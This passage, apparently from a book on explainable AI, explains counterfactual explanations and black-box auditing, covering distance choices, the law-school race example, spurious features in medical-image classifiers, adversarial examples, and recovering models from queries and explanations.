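The choice of algorithm matters as well as the choice of distance. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) reports that the results of ten counterfactual algorithms on a single example varied so much that whoever picked the algorithm could get any feature into the explanation. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of how researchers evaluate explanations, also lists the distance measure as a choice that significantly affects results. Deliberate cherry-picking is hard to detect. According to *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual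 Explanations* (2026), it often changes the usual quality measures by less than they already vary among honest explanations, so even an auditor who knows the whole procedure may be unable to tell honest explanations from cherry-picked ones. The paper recommends standard, reproducible procedures over trying to detect cherry-picking afterwards.

### Race in the law-school records

Wachter and colleagues used real law student records to show how much the distance matters. Their small network, with two hidden layers of 20 units each, predicted a student's first-year average grade from the student's earlier grade-point average (GPA), law school entrance exam (LSAT) score, and race, coded as 0 for white and 1 for Black. Fairness researchers use these records because models trained on them are biased against Black students, so Wachter and colleagues expected their network to be biased too.

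They scaled the predictions so that 0 was average, and asked what would have to be different about each of five students for the prediction to be 0. For the two who were above average, this meant a lower prediction. They first measured distance by the sum of squared differences, with no scaling. The search treated race as a continuous number and gave it values such as 0.3, 0.9 and −1.0, which are not valid codes for race. They then ran the search twice for each student, once with race fixed at 0 and once at 1, and kept the nearer result. The table gives the GPA and LSAT score of each counterfactual after this correction, under three measures of distance.

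| Student | Prediction | Squared differences, unscaled | Squared differences, scaled by standard deviation | Absolute differences, scaled by MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, GPA 3.1, LSAT 39.0 | 0.17 | 1.5 and 38.4 | 3.0 and 34.0 | 3.1 and 34.0 |
| White, GPA 3.7, LSAT 48.0 | 0.54 | −1.6 and 45.9 | 3.5 and 33.1 | 3.7 and 32.4 |
| Black, GPA 3.3, LSAT 28.0 | −0.77 | 5.3 and 28.9, white | 3.4 and 33.4, white | 3.3 and 33.5, white |
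| Black, GPA 2.4, LSAT 28.5 | −0.83 | 4.8 and 29.4, white | 2.6 and 35.7, white | 2.4 and 35.8, white |
| White, GPA 2.7, LSAT 18.3 | −0.57 | 8.4 and 20.6 | 2.9 and 34.1 | 2.7 and 34.9 |

Without scaling, one point of GPA counts as much as one point on the exam, although GPAs cover a much narrower range. The search therefore changed mostly the GPA and produced impossible values such as 8.4 and −1.6. With scaling by the standard deviation, the GPAs barely moved, and with the MAD they didn't move at all. All three sets of results came from the same network, but someone who saw only the first might think it relied mainly on GPA, while someone who saw only the last might think it ignored GPA.

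Under all three measures, the counterfactuals for both Black students changed their race to white, and those for the white students left race alone. Wachter and colleagues conclude that the network's treatment of the Black students depended on race. The inference is sound even though the exam score changed too. If race had made no difference, changing it back would have left the prediction at 0 and brought the counterfactual closer to the real student, so the nearest counterfactual would not have included the change of race. This assumes that the search found the nearest counterfactual, but anyone with access to the network could check by restoring the student's original race in the counterfactual and running the network again. Two students are enough to show that the dependence exists, but too few to show how much race matters across the whole set of records.

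The white students' results don't show that the network ignores race. The last student's explanation amounts to "had your LSAT score been 34.9, your prediction would have been average", with no mention of race. But it describes the same network, and changing that student's race would presumably have lowered a prediction that the search was trying to raise. More generally, Wachter and colleagues write that a counterfactual which leaves a protected attribute unchanged is no evidence that the attribute was irrelevant, because counterfactuals describe only some of the facts a decision depends on. They add that large-scale statistical analysis is probably a better tool for finding systematic bias than explanations of single decisions.

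Their correction, which allowed only values that students actually have, also removed some evidence. In the first run, the counterfactual for the second white student gave race a value of 0.9. No student has that value, but by the same argument as before, it showed that the network's output for a white student depended on race too. Restricting a search to realistic cases makes its results more useful to the person concerned, but can make them less informative about the model.

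Realism matters even more with photographs, where the same kind of search often finds changes too small for a person to notice.

### When going further undoes the flip

Under the second bank's rule, if an income of 54 gets the applicant the loan, so does any higher income. She would probably take this for granted. Günther and colleagues examine what happens when a rule lacks this property. They imagine a 32-year-old whose bank refuses her a loan and tells her to increase her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year for two years. Her plan assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also get her the loan, which they call monotonicity, and that the advice will still hold when she is 34, which they call stability of the counterfactual. She may also assume that people similar to her would get the same advice, which they call stability around the input.

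All of these can fail. For example, the random forest whose boundary they drew was trained on survey data from California to predict whether people had high incomes, and working longer hours than the counterfactual called for brought the unfavourable prediction back. Barocas and colleagues suggest that a credit model might learn to favour people who have spent two to four years in their job over people who have spent five or more. They also describe an applicant who changes jobs to raise his income, as his letter seems to advise, and fails again because he now has a shorter length of employment, an input the letter never mentioned.

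A counterfactual is stable if it lies strictly inside a set of ranges, one for each input, and the model approves every combination of values within those ranges. An income of 54 fails this test because it gives the applicant exactly 60 points, so she would lose the loan if her savings fell by a pound. An income of 56 passes because it gives her 62 points, and the bank approves every applicant with an income above 55 and savings above 7.5, even in a flagged postcode. The nearest counterfactual therefore usually has no margin, and a stable one is further away.

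Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with neither kind of stability is uninformative, meaning that it doesn't narrow down how the model behaves on other inputs. Suppose we know only that the score is a continuous function, one with no sudden jumps. For any finite number of other applicants and any scores we choose for them, some continuous function gives exactly those scores and also fits the counterfactual. Knowing that more income would also be enough hardly helps, because applicants who differ only in having more income form a line, and a randomly chosen applicant has no chance of falling exactly on it. A stable counterfactual comes with a whole region of approved applicants, which rules out some functions. The theorem depends on knowing so little at the start. If the applicant knew that the bank added up points, she could learn much more from the same letter.

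They propose that whoever provides the explanation add a card stating how far the counterfactual holds. In their example, a loan applicant has no savings, and the model is a decision tree (a branching series of questions about the applicant) trained on German credit records. The card's advice is to open a savings account and put in 100 Deutschmarks. This advice holds as long as the savings are above 100 Deutschmarks and the applicant does not open a checking account. Few people would guess from the counterfactual alone that opening a checking account could lead to a rejection. Housing and other credits make no difference, but changes in other features, such as the applicant's job or number of dependants, may alter the decision. The card also extends the advice to similar applicants younger than 26.5 with no checking account and less than 100 Deutschmarks in savings.

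A second card is for someone with a bachelor's degree who works 25 hours a week and has an unfavourable income prediction. On the card, the suggested change is a master's degree and 32 hours a week. More hours would also work, but the flip to a favourable prediction holds only if the person's education does not go beyond a master's.

These conditions go well beyond a dependence claim, and Günther and colleagues read them off the tree, not the counterfactual. Each question on the way to a decision sets a limit on one input, such as "savings above 100", and together the limits mark out a region in which the decision stays the same. The card's remark that housing makes no difference should be read carefully. If no question on the path concerns housing, changing only the housing leaves the decision as it was, but the path of an applicant with a different job may still include a question about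 housing. A random forest or a neural network has no single path to read, so the provider would need another way to find the region. Günther and colleagues leave for future work whether the cards reduce people's misunderstandings.

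## Testing whether a model relies on a spurious feature

Suppose doctors photograph moles for a medical archive and put a ruler next to the ones that worry them. A classifier trained on the archive could do well by detecting rulers. The ruler would be a spurious feature, one that predicts the right answer in the training data but is irrelevant to the diagnosis. A classifier that relied on it would do badly in a clinic where doctors never use a ruler, or always use one.

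An auditor with black-box access can test whether a skin-cancer classifier relies on rulers in photographs. He takes photographs without a ruler, pastes a ruler beside the mole in a copy of each, and compares the classifier's answers for the two versions. If an answer changes, the classification of that one mole depends on the ruler. To measure how much the classifier relies on rulers overall, he needs many photographs and a rule for counting. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) defines a "spurious score" for this. If the classifier calls 800 photographs without rulers benign, then calls 720 of them malignant when he adds a ruler, the score is 720 divided by 800, or 0.9. Photographs that the classifier already called malignant don't count, because adding a ruler could not change their classification to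 malignant. The paper treats a model as relying on a feature if its score is above 0.85, and as normal if it scores below 0.1 for every class and feature tested.

An investigator also has to check the effects of the edit itself. Pasting a ruler into a photograph leaves an edge and covers some skin, and either could have changed the model's answers. If a blank strip of the same size changes as many answers as the ruler does, the test gives no evidence that the model relies on rulers. Some investigators avoid the problem by altering the skin instead of editing the photograph. DeGrave's doctoral thesis, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), describes a test of a skin-cancer system approved for use in Europe. The investigators compared its outputs before and after marking the skin with gentian violet, a dye surgeons use, and found that the system relied partly on the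 dye.

### How a careful test can still mislead

A photograph has no separate boxes to change one at a time, as a loan form does. If an auditor wants to know whether a classifier is more likely to flag a mole on darker skin, he can darken the skin around the mole. Dimmer lighting would darken the same pixels, though, so a changed answer could mean the classifier responds to skin tone, lighting or both. DeGrave and his colleagues tried to separate the two by changing the brightness of images, and their conclusions varied considerably with the method they used. When two reasonable ways of making the same edit give different results, the auditor has probably not isolated the feature he meant to test.

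A test can also come out negative because the model gets the same information from another feature, called a proxy, as the second bank could if its flagged postcodes stood in for race. Investigators found that a pneumonia detector relied on which hospital a patient had attended, which it identified from the small markers that show left and right on an X-ray. Blacking out the hospital's name would have left those markers in place. The problem is worse with X-rays because some proxies are invisible to doctors. According to DeGrave's thesis, AI systems can predict a patient's race from radiological images, which no physician is known to do, and investigators who looked for an explanation could not find a clear one. An auditor who sees no change after an edit can conclude that this feature, edited in this way, made no difference in these cases, but not that the model ignores the information the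 feature represents.

The most troublesome spurious feature is one that nobody thinks to test. Some systems for detecting a collapsed lung turned out to rely on chest drains, which doctors insert after they have found the condition. The test is easy once someone thinks of chest drains, but until then the system looks accurate.

### Explanations as a way of finding unsuspected features

People often hope that explanations will reveal spurious features. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether they do by planting such features in images. They used knee X-rays, hand X-rays to be classified by bone age, and dog photographs to be classified by breed. For instance, they stamped the hospital tag "MGH" on every hand X-ray from a child who had not reached puberty. In other versions, they added vertical stripes or blurred the background. They confirmed with the spurious score that models trained on these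 images relied on the planted feature, so they knew what a correct explanation should reveal.

"Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation" tested three types of explanation, none of them counterfactual. Attribution maps highlight the pixels that contributed most to an output. TCAV, a concept method, measures how strongly an output responds to a concept the user supplies. A ranking method lists the training images that most influenced a prediction.

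On X-rays with the tag, the attribution maps highlighted it. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, using a similarity score on which anything above 0.75 counts as high. The four attribution methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 on the bone-age task. But maps for normal models, which did not rely on the tag, still scored between 0.46 and 0.61, so someone who saw a highlighted tag could easily have concluded that a normal model relied on it. All four methods did poorly on the blurred background, and someone who looked only at X-rays without the tag could not have seen it highlighted. TCAV gave fewer false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes, but only if the user thought to test for them, and it failed to detect the blur even when the user tested for it.

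Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They warned some participants about possible spurious signals. Unwarned participants gave a model that relied on such a signal a median rating of 3 whichever explanation they saw, and 4 if they saw none. The explanations may have made people slightly warier, but no unwarned group clearly rejected the faulty model, and those who saw influential training images also gave a normal model a 3. Among warned participants, only the TCAV group rejected the faulty model, with a median of 2.

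*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and proposes a different scoring method for fairly comparing types of explanation when the signal is unknown. The user study is still a reason for caution, because it tested what people could do with the explanations.

Counterfactual explanations might do better than attribution maps because a counterfactual search can add features that the input lacks. Given an X-ray without a tag, the search could in principle add one if that would change the decision, whereas an attribution map can't highlight a tag that isn't there. Whether the search adds a tag depends on how it makes changes, and for images the obvious search method usually produces a much less helpful counterfactual.

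### Why the nearest image is often an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. Wachter and colleagues' formula for finding counterfactuals also finds adversarial examples, and they called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name".

A change too small to see can reverse a classifier's decision. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, because each pixel has a value from 0 to 255 for each of red, green and blue. Suppose a classifier multiplies each number by either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results, and a photograph scores 500 points below the threshold. Changing a hundred of the numbers by 100 each might leave a visible spot, but would add at most 100 points. Changing every number by 1 in the right direction would be invisible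 and would add about 1,505 points, enough to cross the threshold.

Real classifiers are more complicated than this sum, and researchers disagree about how far it explains their behaviour. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) gives a more general reason. Realistic photographs are a tiny fraction of all possible lists of 150,528 numbers, and photographs from different classes are usually far apart. A search for the closest image that gets a different answer is therefore likely to end at an image unlike any in the training data, where the classifier's answer is unreliable. Models with a few meaningful inputs, such as income and savings, tend to be more reliable between the cases they have seen.

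There is some disagreement about whether counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are the same thing. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, hold that they are formally equivalent and differ in whether the inputs mean anything to people. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which popular methods for generating them are equivalent, and give upper bounds on how much their results can differ. Freiesleben objects that an adversarial example has to be a mistake. If a classifier of handwritten digits were always right, it would have no adversarial examples, but we could still find the nearest image to a given 3 that it classifies as a different digit, such as a 9 that looks rather like a 3.

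I think Freiesleben is right about the definition, but an auditor can also learn from a model's mistake. In Freiesleben's loan example, an applicant gets a loan by claiming two more pets than she has. Her lie deceives the bank, but it also reveals a spurious feature that anyone can describe. When 150,528 tiny changes to an input change a classifier's answer, the auditor can just as truly say that the answer depends on those changes, but can't name the feature.

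### Artefacts or real features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many of the small input changes that fool a classifier exploit patterns that help it get the right answer. People don't notice these patterns, and a small change can reverse them. The paper called them non-robust features.

The main experiment by Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each training photograph, they chose another class at random, altered the photograph slightly until an ordinary classifier put it in that class, and relabelled it to match. A photograph that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat", so the new training set seemed full of errors to a person. They trained a new classifier on this set and tested it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels. It was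 right 63.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and 95.3 per cent for normal training. The tiny changes towards "cat" must have contained something that is also present in real photographs of cats.

A little of the visible content might have leaked into the new labels, so Ilyas and colleagues also ran a version in which the new label depended on the old one. All the dogs, for example, became cats. Anything the classifier learned from the visible dogs would then lead it to call real dogs cats and lower its score, but it still got 43.7 per cent.

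Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that not every adversarial example exploits such features. Preetum Nakkiran made some that don't, and a new classifier can't learn anything from them that carries over to real photographs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots in one particular set of weights. People can also sometimes perceive the patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses experiments in which people guessed, at rates well above chance, which label a computer had given to most of the adversarial images they saw.

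An auditor could get some idea of whether an altered image exploits a pattern in the data or a quirk of one model by trying it on other classifiers trained separately for the same task. According to Ilyas and colleagues, different models are likely to learn the same non-robust features, so the same change often fools several of them. Nakkiran designed his examples not to transfer. But even if a change transfers, the pattern may still be spurious, because a spurious pattern can predict well on new data from the same source. The test photographs in CIFAR-10 come from the same source as the training photographs, and a hospital tag would predict well on new X-rays from the same hospitals.

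Either way, the audited model's answer depends on the change. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on non-robust features, we can't expect explanations that are both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. Producing counterfactual images that a doctor can read therefore requires steering the search away from those nearest the original image.

### The melanoma audit

The most thorough attempt to test whether a model relies on a spurious feature is *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, a 2023 preprint by DeGrave, Cai and colleagues at the University of Washington and Stanford University. They audited five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless skin growths that look like it. DeepDerm reproduces a well-known academic classifier. ModelDerm is an academic system, and a later version of it won approval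 in Europe. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection are phone apps. The team trained the fifth classifier, a smaller version of the winning entry in a 2020 competition.

For each of five classifiers, the team trained two generative models, which are networks that produce images. One was trained on 20,260 images taken through a dermatoscope (a magnifying instrument for examining skin) and the other on 889 ordinary clinical photographs. Each model received an image and a target for the classifier's output, such as a score between 0.9 and 1, and had to alter the image to hit the target. Training rewarded it for hitting the target, for producing images that a second network couldn't distinguish from real ones, and for making changes it could undo to roughly recover the original.

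In an earlier version of the technique, the second network compared each altered image with real photographs that the classifier scored similarly. This could teach the generative model to add features that were merely common in those photographs. If most high-scoring photographs showed wrinkled skin, for example, the model might have added wrinkles even if they had no effect on the classifier's score. The team changed the comparison to real photographs of any kind, so that training rewarded only changes that moved the score. They also lowered the weight of the penalty for departing from the original image from 100 to 3 to make the differences visible. They therefore deliberately studied images that differed from the originals by more than was needed to change the decision.

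Two dermatologists, each with six years' experience, then removed images with obvious flaws, leaving 192 photographs. For each photograph and each classifier, they compared two altered versions, one classified as benign and one as malignant, without knowing which was which or which classifier the pair came from. They said which image looked more like melanoma and listed every difference they noticed, at first in their own words and later mostly from a list that the team compiled from those answers.

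The most common difference was darker pigment in the growth, noted in most pairs for all five classifiers. Darker usually meant more malignant, as it would to a dermatologist. The exception was ModelDerm on dermatoscope images, which it had not been trained on. Some classifiers also responded to irregular networks of pigment or a bluish-white veil, which dermatologists look for too. Other differences were in the surrounding skin, where the classifiers often disagreed. Brown spots pushed some towards "malignant" and others towards "benign". Hair usually went with "benign" in dermatoscope images. Pinker skin affected most of the classifiers, but in different directions. DeGrave explains in *More than skin deep*, an article from his university's Allen School of computer science, that lighting or colour balance could cause the pinkness.

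The team tested the effect of pinkness by shifting the colour of all 20,260 dermatoscope images and recording how each classifier's output changed. Pinker images got more benign scores from DeepDerm, whose average output fell by as much as 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, and more malignant scores from Scanoma. Both results matched what the dermatologists had seen in the pairs. The shift coloured the growth as well as the skin around it, so the test is good evidence that the classifiers respond to a tint over the whole image, but it doesn't show that they respond to the surrounding skin alone. The same features also varied when the team retrained some of the generative models from scratch.

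The team could not check most of the other features this way, because no existing tool could reliably add, say, an irregular pigment network without changing anything else. For those features, the evidence depends on the assumption that the generative model learned to make only changes that affected the prediction. The law-school counterfactuals were the nearest ones, so the change of race in them had to affect the prediction. The generated images were not the nearest counterfactuals, so they could include irrelevant changes. The team's redesign makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

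### Whether the images show reasoning

The preprint claims to give the first thorough, medically interpretable picture of these classifiers' "reasoning processes", which DeGrave's thesis defines as the mechanisms by which the systems generate predictions. The images don't show those mechanisms. Altered images with more hair tend to get a lower score, but the network might have an internal variable that tracks hair, or it might respond to thin dark lines of any kind. DeGrave and colleagues suggest that hair may give a clue to where on the body the growth is. Any of these would produce the same pairs of images. Training the generative models required the classifiers' weights, which the team extracted from the installation files for the two phone apps. But they used the weights to find out how the output changes with the image, and didn't examine the steps in between.

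The findings are still valuable. The colour experiment supports a claim about the average behaviour of five functions over 20,260 images, and few people would have thought of testing for a pink tint. The rest of the list consists of well-founded suspicions about the same functions. The team do not claim a complete picture of the decision boundary, and they warn that the method reveals little about unusual images. They also warn against treating how often the dermatologists noted a feature as a measure of its importance, because that frequency also depends on how many photographs the feature could apply to, how easily the generative model can draw it and what a dermatologist notices. A non-robust feature of the kind Ilyas and colleagues studied would probably not have made the list.

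Later versions are more careful. The article appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in December 2023 as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*. Its abstract puts "reasoning" in quotation marks, although "inference processes" in the title still sounds like a claim about the steps a classifier takes. The preprint reported that some classifiers based their decisions on irregular pigment networks, while the version in DeGrave's thesis reports that the counterfactual images for those classifiers displayed such networks.

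Google's researchers made a more modest claim for a similar study. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang and Cole-Lewis, 2024) applies a generative model called StylEx to classifiers for eight tasks on chest X-rays and two types of eye photograph. StylEx changes one attribute of an image at a time, and the software ranks the attributes by their influence on the classifier. An attribute can still combine several things that a person would name separately, but it is easier to tell which change was responsible than in the melanoma pairs, where several things could differ at once. The study also included tasks for which doctors already knew some of the right answers. The method passed these tests, finding for example the spoke-like opacities of a cataract. In the melanoma audit, the team did not know in advance any feature that the classifiers were using.

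A panel of clinicians, social scientists and others then interpreted the attributes. One classifier, which estimated haemoglobin from photographs of the eye, gave lower values when the eyeliner was thicker. Women wear more make-up than men and tend to have less haemoglobin, so eyeliner was probably a proxy for sex. Another classifier, which predicted race from chest X-rays, responded to the apparent position of the collarbones. Collarbones look different depending on whether the patient is X-rayed standing up or in a hospital bed. The researchers checked their data and found that the proportions of racial groups differed between the two kinds of X-ray in the direction they expected.

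Lang and Cole-Lewis write that the method generates hypotheses and does not establish causality. That is clearly right about health, since putting on eyeliner does not lower anyone's haemoglobin, but it seems too cautious about the classifier. If thickening the eyeliner in an image, and changing nothing else, lowers the classifier's estimate, then the eyeliner is a cause of that estimate by Woodward's test.

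## Recovering the decision function with more queries

Thickening the eyeliner in a photograph can show that a classifier's estimate depends on eyeliner, but not how the classifier treats other photographs. Supporting a claim about the whole decision function requires many more queries, or some prior knowledge of what kind of function it is. The second bank's loan rule shows how much that prior knowledge helps.

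That bank adds a point for every £1,000 of income and two for every £1,000 of savings, subtracts ten for a flagged postcode, and lends at 60 points or more. It refused an applicant with an income of 40, savings of 8 and a flagged postcode (money is in thousands of pounds throughout). Suppose an outsider doesn't know the rule and can only submit applications and read "yes" or "no". He finds that the same applicant would pass with an income of 104, so the decision changes somewhere between 40 and 104. If he halves that range with each query, as in the earlier search on income, six queries narrow it from 64 to 1. The decision changes at 54, which is 14 above her real income.

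He makes six more queries, on savings between 8 and 72, and finds that the decision changes at 15, which is 7 above her real savings. Raising her income by 14 therefore has the same effect as raising her savings by 7, so savings weigh twice as much. He then removes the flag from her postcode and searches on income again. The decision now changes at 44, only 4 above her real income, so the flag counts against her as much as losing 10 of income. If he gives income a weight of 1, the threshold is her score at an income of 54 with the flag, which is 54 + 16 − 10, or 60. (The choice of 1 doesn't matter, since a bank that doubled every number in its rule would make the same decisions.) He has recovered the rule with 18 queries, plus four to check the ends of the ranges.

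Each crossing is known only to the nearest £1,000, so the weight on savings could be anywhere from about 1.9 to 2.3. Halving the interval ten more times would locate each crossing to within a pound.

A more serious weakness is that he assumed the rule was linear, meaning that it multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. A rule identical to the bank's, except that savings above 20 earn no further points, would give the same answers to all 22 of his queries. But an applicant with an income of 15, savings of 30 and an unflagged postcode scores 75 under the bank's rule and 55 under the other, so only the bank's rule approves her.

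He could look for such differences by testing his recovered rule on new applications. With incomes and savings in whole thousands from 0 to 100, and either kind of postcode, there are 20,402 possible applications, and the two rules disagree on 3,700 of them. If he tested fifteen at random, he would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one disagreement. He might need far more if he drew them from the bank's real customers, because few people combine a very low income with large savings.

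### When one counterfactual is enough

An outsider who receives counterfactual explanations can do much better than one who gets only yes or no. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) consider an auditor who wants to know whether a model is sensitive to one feature, such as postcode. The model is sensitive if at least one pair of inputs that differ only in that feature get different decisions. The auditor can query random pairs of this kind until he finds one that does. If a share ε of such pairs get different decisions, he needs to test about (1/ε) × ln(1/δ) pairs to reduce his chance of missing them all to δ. In the second bank's rule, removing the flag changes the decision for 330 of the 10,201 combinations of income and savings, or about 3 per cent. He would need just over 90 pairs, and so more than 180 queries, for a 95 per cent chance of finding one.

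He needs only one query if he gets the right type of counterfactual explanation. Yadav and colleagues assume a linear model and measure straight-line distance. The shortest route from a point to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it, and a perpendicular step changes each input in proportion to its weight. For the refused applicant, the nearest counterfactual raises income by 0.13 and savings by 0.27 and lowers the postcode flag by 1.33. These changes are in the ratio 1 to 2 to −10, the same ratio as the weights, and the new point lies on the boundary, which gives the threshold. The postcode flag ends up at −0.33, a value no applicant can have, so the letter would be useless to her. Without explanations, the number of queries needed to learn a linear model grows with the number of inputs.

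This result depends on the choice of distance. The auditor tests whether the counterfactual changed the feature at all. The counterfactual in the bank's actual letter, based on the unsquared distance that Wachter and colleagues preferred, changed only income. If he applied the test to that letter, he would wrongly conclude that postcode made no difference.

Yadav and colleagues also assume that the auditor knows what kind of model the owner uses and that the owner answers truthfully. The auditor could not detect an owner who answered every query from a different model, so Yadav and colleagues suggest giving the model to a trusted third party. If the decisions are truthful but the explanations may not be, the auditor has to check that each counterfactual really is the nearest, which can be computationally hard. An owner can also train the model so that counterfactual searches make it look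 fair, as Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) showed in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*.

For decision trees, Yadav and colleagues used a different explanation, the list of questions that led to the decision. In the worst case their method has to explore the whole tree, but on average it needed far fewer queries. On a tree of 1,030 questions and outcomes trained on credit records, it took an average of 54 queries to find that the tree used the applicant's sex, compared with 905 for random testing. On a tree trained on land-cover data, their method averaged 2 queries and random testing averaged 9, because random testing is already quick when a feature often affects the decision.

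Banks usually explain only refusals, which changes these results slightly. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (Dissanayake and Dutta, 2024) shows that one query always reveals a linear model if its owner explains both refusals and approvals. If the owner explains only refusals and the queries are random, the chance of recovering the model after *n* queries is 1 − (1 − *v*)ⁿ, where *v* is the share of possible inputs that the model refuses. If it refuses a tenth of them, 29 queries give a 95 per cent chance. Someone who has already been refused can recover the model from her own letter, provided that the explanation in it uses straight-line distance.

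### Boundaries that bend

Few modern models are linear, but many neural networks consist of linear pieces joined at bends, like the rival loan rule, which bends at savings of 20. In these networks, the bends come from a common type of unit called a ReLU, which outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) used this structure to recover a whole network from explanations in the form of gradients, the lists of slopes that many methods use to highlight the important parts of an image.

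For a linear model, one gradient gives all the weights. For a network with a single hidden layer of ReLU units, the gradient stays the same within each flat piece and changes when the input crosses a bend. The algorithm searches a random line through the input space by halving intervals, as the outsider did with income, until two close points have one bend between them. The difference between the gradients at those points gives the weights of the unit that causes the bend, except for their sign. The algorithm repeats this for every unit, then finds the signs by solving a set of equations based on the network's outputs.

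Milli and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this method produces a network that gives the same output as the original on every input. The number of queries grows only slightly faster than the number of units and doesn't depend on the number of input features. Someone who sees scores but no gradients can estimate each slope by changing one feature slightly, which multiplies the number of queries by the number of features. The proof requires that no unit's weights be a linear combination of the other units' weights, which rules out networks with more units than input features. It also requires exact scores, which a bank that answers only yes or no doesn't provide.

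For larger networks, they trained a copy to match the original's outputs and gradients. On handwritten digits, a copy of a small image network reached 95 per cent accuracy after 10 gradient queries, but needed 1,000 when the queries returned only outputs. This measures accuracy at recognising digits rather than agreement with the original, and two networks that are both 95 per cent accurate can disagree on up to a tenth of the images. Knowing the right type of network also mattered. For one pair of larger networks of different designs, gradients reduced the number of queries tenfold when one was the copy and hardly at all when the other was.

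Counterfactuals can also trace a curved boundary. If distance is measured in a straight line, the line from any point to its nearest counterfactual meets the boundary at a right angle, so each counterfactual gives a point on the boundary and the boundary's direction there. If the boundary is smooth and the approved region is convex, meaning that anyone whose figures lie between those of two approved applicants is also approved, the flat surfaces touching the boundary at these points fit around the region like the faces of a cut gem. Dissanayake and Dutta prove that with *n* random queries and *d* input variables, the average share of inputs on which this approximation is wrong shrinks in proportion to *n* to the power −2/(*d* − 1).

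Halving the error takes twice as many queries with three inputs, but about a thousand times as many with 21. So even a guarantee that the boundary is smooth and convex may not help an auditor much if the model has many inputs.

Another result covers ReLU networks whose boundaries aren't convex. It divides the input space into small cells and assumes that the boundary is flat within each cell it crosses, so one nearest counterfactual per cell is enough to recover the boundary there. The chance of recovering the whole boundary is then at least 1 − *k*(1 − *v*)ⁿ, where *n* is the number of queries, *k* is the number of cells the boundary crosses, and *v* is the smallest share of inputs whose nearest counterfactual falls in any one of those cells. If *k* were 100 and *v* were 0.001, about 7,600 queries would give at least a 95 per cent chance. If *v* were 0.0001, the number would be about 76,000.

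An outsider doesn't know *k* or *v*, and Dissanayake and Dutta acknowledge that they can't characterise them exactly. A small pocket of refusals in a remote part of the space makes *v* tiny, and the auditor's queries may give no sign that the pocket exists. The formula implies that some number of queries would be enough, but the auditor can't use it to tell when he has reached that number.

In practice they train an approximate copy, treating counterfactuals as points at or near the boundary. An earlier method treated them as ordinary approved applications. Given one refused application with 46 points and its counterfactual at 60, a copy trained that way tends to put the threshold between the two, which is too low. After 400 queries, their copies agreed with the original networks on 94 to 99 per cent of test records from four datasets about income, credit and reoffending, compared with 89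 to 92 per cent for the earlier method. On inputs drawn evenly from the whole space, agreement was 90 to 96 per cent.

That much agreement is more than enough to steal a model, and Wachter and colleagues were right to want a limit on how many counterfactuals a company must provide. But the few per cent of cases where the copy and the original disagree may include the ones that matter to an audit. The type of counterfactual also affected the results. After 200 queries, copies built with one method that produces realistic counterfactuals, often well inside the approved region, agreed with the original on only 82 per cent of test records, compared with 96 per cent for copies built from the nearest counterfactuals.

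### What 3,000 clean queries show

An auditor can estimate how often a decision function does something without assuming anything about its shape. Suppose he draws 3,000 of the bank's past applications at random, submits them all, and finds that every decision matches the rule he recovered. If the model departed from the rule in 0.1 per cent of applications, the chance of a sample with no departures would be 0.999^3000, or just under 5 per cent. He can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the model departs from the rule in less than about 0.1 per cent of applications. The calculation is the same whether the model has three inputs or 150,528. If each check requires a pair of applications, as in the test for sensitivity to postcode, he needs 3,000 pairs, or 6,000 queries.

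Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, recommend treating an audit as this kind of statistical test, and compare its starting assumption to a presumption in law. The auditor above presumed that the model departs from the rule at least 0.1 per cent of the time, and 3,000 clean queries were enough to reject this. If he had presumed that the model always follows the rule, he would have had no grounds to reject that presumption after ten clean queries or after 3,000. Whoever sets the presumption therefore decides how many clean queries a model needs to pass the audit.

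The bound applies only to applications like those he sampled. If the bank expands into a new region or begins lending to students, the 0.1 per cent figure no longer covers its decisions. Even for the original customers, the figure is an average, so a million applications a year could include up to about a thousand departures, all affecting the same small group. If one street supplies 1 in 2,000 applicants, there is a 22 per cent chance that the sample includes nobody who lives there, and the bank could then be refusing everyone on that street without the sample showing it.

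Rare combinations of inputs are even harder to find. Suppose a model has twenty yes-or-no inputs and misbehaves only when all of them are "yes". If an auditor sets each input by tossing a coin, that combination comes up on average once in 1,048,576 queries, and 3,000 queries have about a 0.3 per cent chance of including it. An auditor who already suspected the combination could test it with one query.

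### Behaviour in tests and in use

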